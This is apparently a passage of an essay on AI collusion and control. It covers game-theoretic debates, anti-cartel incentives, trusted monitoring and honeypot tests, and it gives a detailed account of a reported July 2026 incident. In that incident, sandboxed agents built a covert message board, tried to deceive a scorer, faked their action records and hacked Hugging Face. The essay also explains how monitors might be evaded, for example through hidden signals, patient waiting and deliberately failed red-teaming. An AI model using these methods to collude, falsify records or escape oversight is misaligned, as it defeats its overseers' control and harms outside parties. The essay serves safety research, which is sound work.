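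The longer a plot takes, the more likely it is that a member will report it. If each agent has a 2 per cent chance of reporting in any given month, a plot with ten members has only a 9 per cent chance of staying secret for a year. If the members can go from invitation to takeover in ten minutes, they have little to fear from informers. All of this depends on an invented reporting rate, and cases such as that of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are a better guide to how often real agents report one another.

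### Whether very capable systems would cooperate anyway

Two superintelligences may conspire even if their goals differ and one is set to supervise the other. AIs whose goals differ from ours probably also have goals that differ from one another's, but *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects the hope that this would leave them no reason to conspire. Yudkowsky rejects it too, and expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another. If they would all gain by cooperating, he thinks they may find a way that their designers never thought of. Two systems have nothing to gain from a deal only if their goals are exact opposites, and he doubts that developers have enough control over an AI's goals to build such a pair.

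Christiano illustrated the worry in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), although it didn't convince him. Every day, two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent stops the theft, the thief loses 2 and the other agent gains 1. It looks as if neither agent will ever get away with a cookie, because each always gains by stopping the other.

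But if the agents can commit themselves to leaving each other alone, both can steal a cookie every day. If the designers make commitments impossible, repetition can do the same job. An agent that steals its own cookie and also stops the other's theft gets 2 that day instead of 1, but the arrangement is then over. If δ is the chance that each day will be followed by another, leaving the other agent alone is worthwhile when

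1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which means that δ must be at least one half. The designers can respond by letting the agents meet only once, but the agents may then cooperate by reading or simulating each other. Each repair leaves some other route open, and the designers can't be sure that they have found the last one.

Christiano's reply depends on how developers train the agents. The usual method adjusts a model slightly after each example. If it scores each decision separately, in the situation the agent actually faced, then in well-behaved cases the model's average score provably ends up at least about as good as that of any fixed rule applied to the same situations. "Always stop the thief" is such a rule and scores well every time, so training pushes the agent towards it, even if the other agent will retaliate tomorrow. An agent trained this way doesn't learn to give up reward today to protect an arrangement.

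This is a good reason to reward agents for individual decisions where possible. It doesn't help with agents that developers reward for the results of long tasks, since those agents can learn that restraint now can bring more reward later. It also applies only to the score agents get in training, and an agent with goals of its own might stop every thief in training and then behave differently when it sees a real chance of taking power.

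Drexler's reply to Yudkowsky is partly about the burden of proof. Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that wouldn't do not refute him. To dismiss the whole approach, a critic would have to show that every possible arrangement fails. His logic is fair, but the company has to know whether its own arrangement works, and it can't infer that from the fact that some arrangement would.

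He also thinks Yudkowsky has the wrong kind of system in mind. If people can do all the important work with systems that aren't agents, they will never build the twenty conspiring agents Yudkowsky describes.

But if the systems do have lasting goals, Yudkowsky expects greater intelligence to let them predict one another well enough to cooperate. Drexler argues that systems clever enough to infer the existence of others like themselves, even in near isolation, would also infer the existence of critics and competitors unlike themselves, and conclude that collusion was too risky.

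Either could be right, depending on whether any of the critics would report a plot. Clever conspirators are more likely to realise whether one would, but that gives them a reason to give up only if the answer is yes. Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people can build a group of very capable systems that includes at least one system that would rather report a plot than join it, and that the others can't get around. Yudkowsky thinks people who could predict an AI's choices that well wouldn't need several AIs to check one another, because they could build one that cooperated with them.

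Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but he asks what those AIs could do about stronger ones that others build six months later. Drexler would have them design defences and test them with mock attacks, so that whatever later systems planned would have little effect. Yudkowsky would rather use a single AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, because AIs that spy on one another have to think about minds and deception. This is a real drawback of Drexler's approach, since a reviewer that has learned to find hidden plots has also learned a good deal about how to hide one.

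The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, takes a view between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He finds Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of AIs. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained two-player game, the probability of collusion approaches 1 as the players become superintelligent. His example is debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue against each other before a human judge. Each debater has to win over only one other AI, and there is no third AI to expose them.

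Dalrymple also favours jobs in which an AI can affect how fast an answer arrives but not whether it is correct. Suppose a program looks for the cheapest delivery route by ruling out whole groups of routes that provably can't beat the best one found so far. An AI can suggest which group to examine first. If it makes bad suggestions, the search takes longer, but the program still finds the cheapest route. Even if AIs in such jobs colluded perfectly, they would mostly just cause delays.

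### What works against cartels

Many of the methods that Idowu and colleagues propose to turn conspiring AIs against one another come from the fight against cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly fix prices or rig bids. When only the first member to confess gets full immunity, every member has a reason to confess before the others do. In 2016, for example, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros. One member, MAN, escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel. Others that cooperated later got smaller reductions.

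The company could make its agents a similar offer. Suppose that reporting a plot is worth *R* to the agent that reports first, while staying out is still worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the plot succeeds, joining beats reporting only when

30*p* − 20 > *R*.

If *R* is 5, an agent has to be 83 per cent sure of success for joining to be the better choice, instead of 67 per cent. This changes the outcome of the three-agent plot, where each agent thinks there is an 81 per cent chance that the other two will join. Joining is worth 4.3 and reporting is worth 5, so an agent that gets the invitation now does better by reporting it.

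An agent may still keep quiet if it fears revenge. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposed rule for pricing algorithms that addresses this fear. If one seller abandons a cartel by cutting its price and the others cut theirs to punish it, the authorities make up the revenue it loses. If the rule works, all the sellers cut their prices at once and the authorities never pay anything. At the company, protecting an informer would mean preventing the server agents from deleting it.

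Penalties can work well when people can measure what they want to prevent. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues cite, pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high. The researchers then penalised any program whose price was above the market average, and collusion almost disappeared as they raised the penalty. They could detect the offence from prices alone, but no comparable number would reveal a plot to take over the company.

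Audits could work better on AIs than on firms. Competition authorities look for suspicious patterns, such as bidders taking turns to win contracts, and investigate those cases in depth. They can't rerun a firm's decision to see what it would have done under different conditions, but the company running the AIs can restart a reviewer from a saved state, remove one message from a coding agent, and see whether the reviewer still approves the code. It can repeat this hundreds of times. If it also audits some cases at random, agents can't rely on behaving well only when they expect an audit.

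Changing who takes part is another way to break up a cartel. Until 2012, three French mobile operators avoided selling cheap plans that would have competed with their expensive ones. When a fourth operator entered the market, they launched cheap brands to keep their customers. The company could similarly replace some of its agents every few weeks with new ones that aren't part of any existing agreement. That should disrupt agreements the agents reached while working, though a new copy of the same model may be just as likely to enter into one.

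### Where the comparison with cartels fails

A regulator can investigate a cartel for years and fine it long afterwards, as the European Commission did with the truck makers, because the cartel doesn't threaten the regulator's power to punish it. After a successful AI takeover, nobody would be left to impose a penalty. Penalties therefore influence an agent only through the chance that the plot fails, and a reward for informers helps only if someone informs in time to stop the takeover.

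Firms also find it hard to escape their records, whereas developers can copy, modify or restart an AI with almost no effort. If the company bans a coding agent and its developer supplies a version with slightly different weights, it isn't clear whether the ban still applies. The threat of a ban may not have worried the original agent either, since it may not care what happens to later versions.

Collusion is also harder to establish between AI agents than between firms, which may have left emails about a joint price rise. Two agents that approve the same bad code may have conspired, or they may have learned the same mistake from the same training data. Idowu and colleagues point out that some agents may even collude without any internal state that corresponds to knowing it, and so have nothing to confess. This is a serious problem for offers of leniency to pricing programs, but it matters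 less for a planned takeover, because an agent that invites another to join a plot presumably represents the plot in some form.

Rewards for reporting can also produce false reports. An agent might accuse a rival, or two agents might take turns to collude and confess. If plots are rare, even an honest informer can accuse mostly innocent agents. Suppose one agent in a thousand is plotting, and an informer catches 90 per cent of plotters but also accuses one honest agent in a hundred. Only about 8 per cent of the agents it accuses would be guilty. An AI may also be able to offer only a summary or a probability, whereas human whistleblowers can bring documents. The company should reward only evidence that its staff can check, although this gives conspirators a reason to prefer plots that are too complicated to explain.

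### Rewarding AIs that side with people

An AI reviewer that has been invited to collude will cooperate with someone whatever it does. A comment on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* makes this point about monitors, which can cooperate with either the agent they watch or the person they report to. People can try to make cooperating with them the better option for the AI.

Carlsmith prefers to give AIs this reason by making honesty more rewarding. He is very wary of threatening them with punishment, for moral and practical reasons. Nobody may know what a given AI wants, but people can offer things that are useful for almost any goal, such as computing power on an isolated machine or some say over what happens to its future copies. They could also save a copy of the AI and promise to reward it later, when researchers are better at finding out what it wanted and whether it cooperated.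 The AI's response to an offer would also be evidence about its goals. If an agent that claims to care only about helping users accepts the computing power and spends it on something bizarre, the company would learn that the claim was false.

Some rewards work without anybody having to identify the honest AIs. If every AI had certain legal protections, and expected to lose them if the legal order collapsed, each would have something to lose from a takeover. (An AI that expected to run the world afterwards might not miss them much.)

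An offer changes nothing if the AI doesn't believe it. Suppose the company promises an agent something worth 5 for confessing to a plot, but the agent expects to lose 20 if the staff break their word and retrain it. If *c* is the chance that they keep the promise, confessing is worth

5*c* − 20(1 − *c*) = 25*c* − 20.

The agent does better by quietly dropping out unless it is more than 80 per cent sure it can trust the staff. Developers control nearly everything their agents see and often deceive them in tests, so making an agent that confident could be hard.

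Fake invitations to join a plot are a good defence. If accepting a fake gives an agent a payoff of -20, and it can't tell fakes from real invitations, it should refuse every invitation once more than a third are fake, even if a real plot would be certain to succeed. But fake invitations also make offers of amnesty harder to believe, because an agent that knows its employers send them may conclude that the offers are fake too. Carlsmith suggests keeping one channel that staff never use to deceive an AI, putting promises in public records that would be hard to forge, and building a history of keeping those promises. The people who make an offer could also take lie detector tests.

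More intelligent agents are better at telling genuine offers from fake ones, so fake invitations become less effective and genuine offers more effective. As its agents improve, the company should probably rely less on tricks and more on promises that it keeps. Short-term promises are the easiest to keep, since the company largely controls how it treats the AIs on its own machines. A promise that has to hold for decades may need government support, which a later government could withdraw.

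A rival coalition of AIs can make offers too, and Carlsmith warns that this could lead to a bidding war. In the three-agent plot, a reviewer values joining at 4.3, so the company's offer of 5 is enough. If the coding agent doubles the reviewer's share, success is worth 20 to the reviewer and joining is worth 0.81 × 20 − 0.19 × 20 = 12.4, so the company has to offer more than that. The coalition can make large offers because it is promising what now belongs to people.

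People have an advantage in such a contest because the coalition has to keep all three members, so they need to win over only one. They can also make promises through contracts and courts that already exist, whereas conspirators ask to be trusted while they lie and break the law, and successful revolutionaries often turn on one another. If the reviewer thinks there is only an even chance that the coding agent will hand over the larger share, and the reviewer gets nothing otherwise, joining is again worth 4.3 and the company's offer of 5 is enough. The coalition can reduce this doubt by dividing control of the machines beforehand.

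How much people would have to offer also depends on what the AI wants. If a modest amount of computing power would give it most of what it values, people could easily provide that. If it values each additional resource nearly as much as the last, they might have to give away a large share of the world's future to keep the rest, which would be a serious loss even if the offer worked. An AI almost certain to succeed in a takeover has little reason to accept only part of what it could take. Carlsmith is therefore most optimistic about making such offers to earlier, weaker AIs, whose chances of a takeover are poor enough that a small but reliable reward looks better.

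## The July 2026 case of isolated agents that built a shared message board

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents had the chance to join a plot or report it. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It put each agent in a sandbox meant to keep it from reaching the internet or the other agents. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate anyway. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

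Most of what the public knows about the case comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's report is mainly about the security failures. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by outside investigators and examines what the agents did and what reasons they gave.

### Warning signs from May to July

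The agents ran in separate sandboxes but all used one internal service to install software. OpenAI traces the first note to 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in that service requesting it, in case another agent had it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. By late May, they had used information from these notes to reach the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this.

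On 27 June a security alert led staff to a group of agents in a later test. The staff worked out that the agents were using the service as a message board, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Staff investigated and found that agents had gained administrator powers over the service, so they took it offline and replaced it with a fresh copy without the old messages. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incidents still didn't realise that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

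Testing resumed on 7 July. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 that day, and by 17:00 on 8 July agents were exchanging messages again, by a different method. Late that evening another agent, unaware of these exchanges, started the message board that most of the agents came to use.

Closing the old channel and deleting its messages had therefore gained OpenAI less than a day of testing. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the activity had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed. The July agents had no access to the old messages, but they may have learned in training that looking for other agents was worthwhile. If so, deleting every file in the system would not remove the habit.

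### How roles and plans emerged

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a known vulnerability and had to use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, although nobody meant to set impossible tasks. Agents that got one of these programs began looking for ways to cheat, which often led them to the shared service and then to the board.

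Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to work out the hidden data for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how each agent had got its answer. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this scorer. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

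The board began with a single request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. About ten hours after the board opened, a newer agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, and the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The newer agent divided the work into three main projects: swapping the programs the agents had to attack for easier ones, altering the records of what agents had done, and tampering with the scoring itself. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

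Some of the research required agents to risk failing their own tasks. For example, an agent could arrange for its sandbox to send information about the scorer to the board after its run ended, when the agent could no longer benefit. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try such experiments. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its score was already lost, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The agent apparently agreed.

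Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They also found a lot of confusion. Agents overwrote one another's work, announced theories that others soon disproved, and sometimes broke their own sandboxes. One announced a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The group never found a general way past the scorer in the period under investigation, and it isn't clear how much of the coordination helped.

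### The attack and who discovered it

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research, as some agents hoped the company's private data would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that users had exposed online, and it posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part then, and the share soon rose above 90 per cent. That afternoon another agent ran its own programs on the servers, and it became one of several coordinators that divided the others into teams.

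The agents eventually gained administrator-level access to one group of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Then, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, and the main coordinators were all gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

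Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had done it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July, six days after its agents had lost access to Hugging Face. It connected this activity to the break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

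### How the agents met the requirements for coordination

The agents had compatible goals, because a general way to fool the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task. They also had little trouble finding willing partners. About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood messages that seem far too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because similar models with similar tasks already shared most of the context. As far as anyone knows, nobody had trained the agents to carry out this plan, but one OpenAI researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some settings.

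The agents didn't need to agree on a plan beforehand or act at the same time. One agent could post a discovery, and others could build on it hours later. The board also served as a memory, because an agent's notes remained after its run ended and a successor could continue the work.

The agents also didn't need much confidence in one another. An agent with an impossible task expected to fail anyway, so it had little to lose, and almost any chance of success was reason enough to join. One agent considering an experiment that would end its run reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI might have made such agents harder to recruit by giving them credit for reporting that a task was impossible, because they would then have had something to lose.

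Secrecy was the requirement the agents worked on least. They often thought about getting past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. The agents were very interested in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contain small tests in which an agent successfully faked part of what it had done. Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain this interest, it wanted to fool the scorer. The board stayed out of human view mainly because nobody was reading it. A plot that depends on staff not looking is much easier to stop than one that can survive inspection, but these agents had no need to attempt the second kind.

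The agents could enforce agreements only loosely. They could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to wait, or veto an action, and the others often complied. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents adopted the method within a day. The agents rarely traded favours, and the investigators didn't notice any that pursued only their own tasks and left the common work to others. This may be because they were nearly all copies of one another, or because cooperating required them to give up so little. Their agreements would be much harder to maintain if they were dividing lasting power.

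### How many refused, and how many told a person

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. At most 53 didn't, and Wijk and colleagues give no reason for most of these. They describe one agent that refused outright. It recognised another agent's work as malicious and decided to stay away from it.

Other agents ruled out only some actions. One that had the power to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines decided against it because it considered this ethically risky and outside its task, but it went on using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. The agent that had found the credentials vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

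Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

No agent alerted a person. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others thought they had no way to report anything, though they didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

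If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none would report it would have been less than one in a million. So the real rate was far lower, the agents' decisions were far from independent, or, as seems likely, both. Nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, so their silence is much weaker evidence than 700 separate decisions would be. They also had no obvious way to report to staff and, as far as the published accounts show, no promise of a reward. The case is therefore weak evidence about how agents with both would behave, but a company that relies on informers shouldn't expect them to come forward without being asked.

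### Three investigators, six days and an AI assistant

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI invited them to its offices for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for six days in all. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

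At first the investigators had about 285 records of agents' runs, which OpenAI later estimated contained only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack. By the third visit they had about 1,300, which covered more than 90 per cent of the activity on the board. They learned only then that agents had successfully faked parts of their records. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public account would have been considerably milder.

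OpenAI also set the period, officially 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' compromise of parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also left out several questions that matter a great deal for takeover, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

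The records were too long for three people to read and the investigators had little time, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, so they were depending on a potentially untrustworthy AI to explain what other AIs had done. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Wijk told reporters that the main problem was that the analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

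Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's own systems is better evidence of how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, pointed out that outside inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. She saw no reason why AI companies couldn't allow the same.

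METR's own standard for a full investigation was also higher. In July it had proposed that outside researchers should be able to run every model involved and examine the training data, which it said could take weeks or months. In the OpenAI case, outside researchers could do neither. OpenAI had shut down the main model and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their findings. It called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to better support later investigations. Wijk and colleagues also praised the company's openness, and they stand by their conclusions. But they acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that while drafting they considered whether harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.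 This is no reason to doubt the main findings, several of which embarrass OpenAI, but it is some reason to doubt that the period OpenAI chose included the worst of the agents' behaviour.

### A cheating scandal or a warning about takeover

OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of models trying to solve their test. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the break-in took a similar view, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it explored what it could do.

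The agents' stated reasons largely support this. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts at similar tasks. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. GPT-5.6 Sol made these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them in detail, but the classifications fit what the agents did. Control over people was not among the listed motives, and the agents that agreed to end their own runs for an experiment were plainly not trying to survive at any cost.

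But 66 of the same 100 also sought shared infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any goal. These agents had gone rogue in Carlsmith's sense, since nobody had meant them to have such power. Although their aim was modest, they attacked an outside company when doing so seemed likely to help.

Cotra's personal opinion is that the incident is a major warning, and possibly the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical known case of AI cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. This one involved more than a thousand agents and projects that outlasted the agents that began them. She feels that it is more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full takeover. In the route she has in mind, agents would first set up a hidden operation on the AI company's own computers, then weaken the systems meant to find it and recruit newer models. As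 the company handed more of its work to AIs, the group would gain control of the company, and by then governments and armies might depend on the same AIs. She expects that within about six months, leading agents will be capable of the first step.

"More than half of the way" is an impression and would be hard to measure. The later steps require agents to deceive people for months and to have goals that last beyond a test, and the July agents showed little sign of either. Their attack largely collapsed once the coordinators stopped running. They were also far from a coordination DSA, since one company could shut them out of its systems by itself.

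Cotra replies to the first point that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. That is plausible, because they learned to fake records that people later read. The real disagreement is over whether they would have tried to fool people, which is close to the question that OpenAI ruled out of scope. The incident is strong evidence that current agents can form a large group without permission, but much weaker evidence about what such a group would do if it could gain lasting power.

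The incident was probably not a fluke. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, though most were much smaller. Wijk and colleagues say that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that led the attack. This removed the immediate danger, but it also means nobody can rerun the model to find out what it would have done with more time or a different goal. OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks, so it doesn't treat the case purely as a security failure.

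The company's plan to prevent another incident covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response, and it is separately reviewing how it handles alignment problems that appear in training and testing. That review may matter as much as any new barrier, because the failure was in deciding how to respond to what monitoring had found. Staff discovered a message board in late June, two weeks before agents used another one to attack Hugging Face.

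## From somewhat-superhuman AIs to agents whose work humans cannot follow

OpenAI's staff were slow to act on the June message board, but they could tell what it was when they looked at it. Agents at that level still mostly use tricks that people can recognise. Agents whose work nobody can follow might coordinate where people can see them without anyone recognising it, so a defence that would stop another July attack could fail completely against them.

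### Why the defence works best against somewhat-superhuman AIs

Somewhat-superhuman agents have fewer ways to coordinate than superintelligent ones. People can block many of these ways in advance and recognise most of the others when agents use them. For example, an engineer who never imagined that agents would leave notes in a software service can still shut the service down after seeing the notes.

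People can also use AIs to help with the monitoring. Following Ryan Greenblatt and other researchers, Carlsmith distinguishes trusted from untrusted labour. A trusted AI is one people can assume isn't working against them, such as GPT-4, which is too weak to scheme. Another copy of the agent under review is untrusted. At the company, a trusted AI could read every message and every code change, then pass the most suspicious ones to the staff. It wouldn't understand everything, but it would stop a coding agent from simply asking a reviewer to ignore the hole in line 40.

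A trusted AI could also rewrite each message in its own words before the recipient reads it. This would probably destroy a signal hidden in the choice or order of words, while keeping the stated meaning. Rewriting is harder with code, where many details must stay the same, and it can't remove a signal that depends on what the message is about.

The company can also test its reviewers by planting security holes in the code they check. Carlsmith, who takes most of these measures from Buck Shlegeris, notes that such tests reveal more about a reviewer than about a coding agent. A disloyal coding agent loses little by waiting, so it can ignore nearly every chance to attack, including all the fake ones. But a disloyal reviewer has to approve its partners' real attacks whenever they arrive, because reporting even one could ruin the plot. If it can't tell a planted hole from a partner's, it will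 approve the planted one too.

Suppose a disloyal reviewer recognises 90 per cent of planted holes as fakes and reports those. After 20 tests, the chance that it has approved none of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the company will probably have caught it. If it recognises 99.9 per cent of the fakes, it has a 98 per cent chance of passing all 20 tests, and the company learns almost nothing. (Honest reviewers miss some holes too, so the staff should plant ones that an honest reviewer would easily find.)

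### The sweet spot

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to radically improve people's defences, but can't disempower people given the safeguards already in place. If the ten agents can find and repair hundreds of security holes a day, but would lose if they tried to seize the servers, the company could use them to make its systems safer before it installs stronger agents.

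The sweet spot has no fixed upper limit, because better safeguards extend it and AIs can help build them. Preventing coordination could matter most here. If the ten agents could take over together but not separately, keeping them apart would let the company use more capable agents than it otherwise could while staying in the sweet spot. The company could also easily leave the sweet spot by accident, for example by setting up a shared log file.

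Some AI safety plans amount to reaching the sweet spot, staying there as long as possible, and having the AIs do an enormous amount of safety work in the meantime. That work would include research on how to shape AIs' motives, better computer security, and ways for rival developers to check that they are all keeping an agreement to slow down.

Carlsmith isn't sure there will be a sweet spot, because by the time AIs can help that much, they may already be able to disempower people. Even if there is one, development may be so fast that people pass through it before they can make much use of it. People might also fail to get good safety work out of the AIs, either because they can't judge its quality or because the AIs deliberately do it badly. And a developer that races to the edge of danger while promising to stop there gives others good reason to doubt that it will.

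One reader objected that the essay treats capability as a single quantity, and that each developer has its own limit on what it can safely use. The second point is especially serious because a careful company gains little from staying in its sweet spot if a rival has left its own. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned such complications in an earlier essay but chose a simpler model.

Uneven abilities are a problem even for a single company, and Carlsmith warns that they may put some strategies beyond people early on. Staff who can follow the ten agents' English messages but not their code can rely on reading the messages, but they need much tighter restrictions on which agents can read each other's code. A single overall capability score would not show this difference.

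### What fails as agents become more capable

As agents improve, people first lose the ability to list every channel in advance. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one hired to protect a painting in a museum and the other to steal it. The guard may realise that there are countless ways to take the painting, most of which look innocent until it is too late. He can't block them all, even though he could have thought of any one of them. So the company might fail to close every channel even if its agents were no cleverer than its engineers. If the agents are superintelligent, there may also be channels that no engineer could have thought of.

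Overseers who can't list every route agents could use to coordinate can still watch for agents using one. This is easier, because recognising a plot takes less skill than inventing it. But it fails when overseers can't tell what a message or action conveys. Suppose a superintelligent coding agent can sort a list in either of two equally good ways, and an AI reviewer treats the choice as a signal. An engineer who reads the program sees only correct code. A large program contains thousands of such choices, and the company would have to write the program itself to take them all away from the agent.

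Overseers also have to check enough actions. If they check a random fraction *q* of all actions, and recognise a harmful action with probability *r* when they check it, then *k* harmful actions all escape notice with probability

(1 − *qr*)ᵏ.

In the example of an agent that needs only five harmful actions, Carlsmith assumes that overseers check one action in a thousand and recognise every harmful action they check. The table compares this example with some harder cases.

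| Harmful actions needed | Share of actions checked | Chance of recognising a harmful action | Chance that all escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 5 | all | 10% | 0.59 |

More capable agents may need fewer harmful actions, and each action is likely to be harder to recognise. Checking more actions helps with the first problem, but overseers would have to check a lot of them. Even if they recognised every harmful action they checked, they would need to check 37 per cent of everything an agent does to have a 90 per cent chance of catching one that needs five harmful actions. They could check everything during an agent's first month, but a patient agent would wait until the full checks ended.

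A trusted AI can select actions for people to review much better than chance, as long as it understands the agents' work. Suppose it ranks all the actions by how suspicious they look, and each harmful action has a 50 per cent chance of landing in the top thousandth. People who read only the top thousandth then have a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five harmful actions, compared with 0.5 per cent if they read the same number at random. But once the trusted AI can no longer understand the agents' work, its ranking may be no better than random, and the chance would then fall back to 0.5 per cent.

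Finally, somebody has to respond before the harm is done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitoring system that covers all internal use of tools by GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, and pages people who can stop the work. This is much better than discovering an attack a week later, but an agent that needs only a few seconds could still finish before anyone answered the page. Stopping the agents may also be dangerous. If a country relies on AIs to fight a war and notices that they are plotting, it may lose the war by switching them off.

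Carlsmith considers the shortage and slowness of checks less fundamental than the other problems, because enough computing power can make automated checks fast and thorough. That seems right when the checker is an AI that people can trust and that understands the work, but more computing power won't help if no such AI exists.

### Why superhuman helpers may collude too

If people and weak AIs can't recognise what a superintelligent agent is doing, the company might ask other superintelligent agents to check it. Carlsmith thinks this leads to a regress:

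1. To catch a superhuman strategy, the company needs a checker with superhuman abilities.
2. If people can't trust the checker, it may collude with the agent it is checking.
3. The two may collude in ways that people couldn't have thought of and can't recognise.
4. To prevent this, the company needs more superhuman help, and the new helper may join the collusion.

Adding a third or fourth untrusted agent doesn't end the regress. The company could ask some of them to look for focal points that the others might use to coordinate, and then remove them. But an agent that reports 99 focal points and keeps the hundredth for itself looks extremely helpful, and people have no way to know that the hundredth exists.

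The company runs into the same difficulty if it tests its defences by having them attacked. With somewhat-superhuman agents, it can order a similar AI to try to break out of a copy of the system. If an escape takes five steps, the company can also test each step separately in the real system, making sure that success at one doesn't let the attacker go on to the next. But to test defences against a superintelligent agent, it needs an attacker of comparable ability, and an untrusted attacker might deliberately fail so that the company leaves a hole open.

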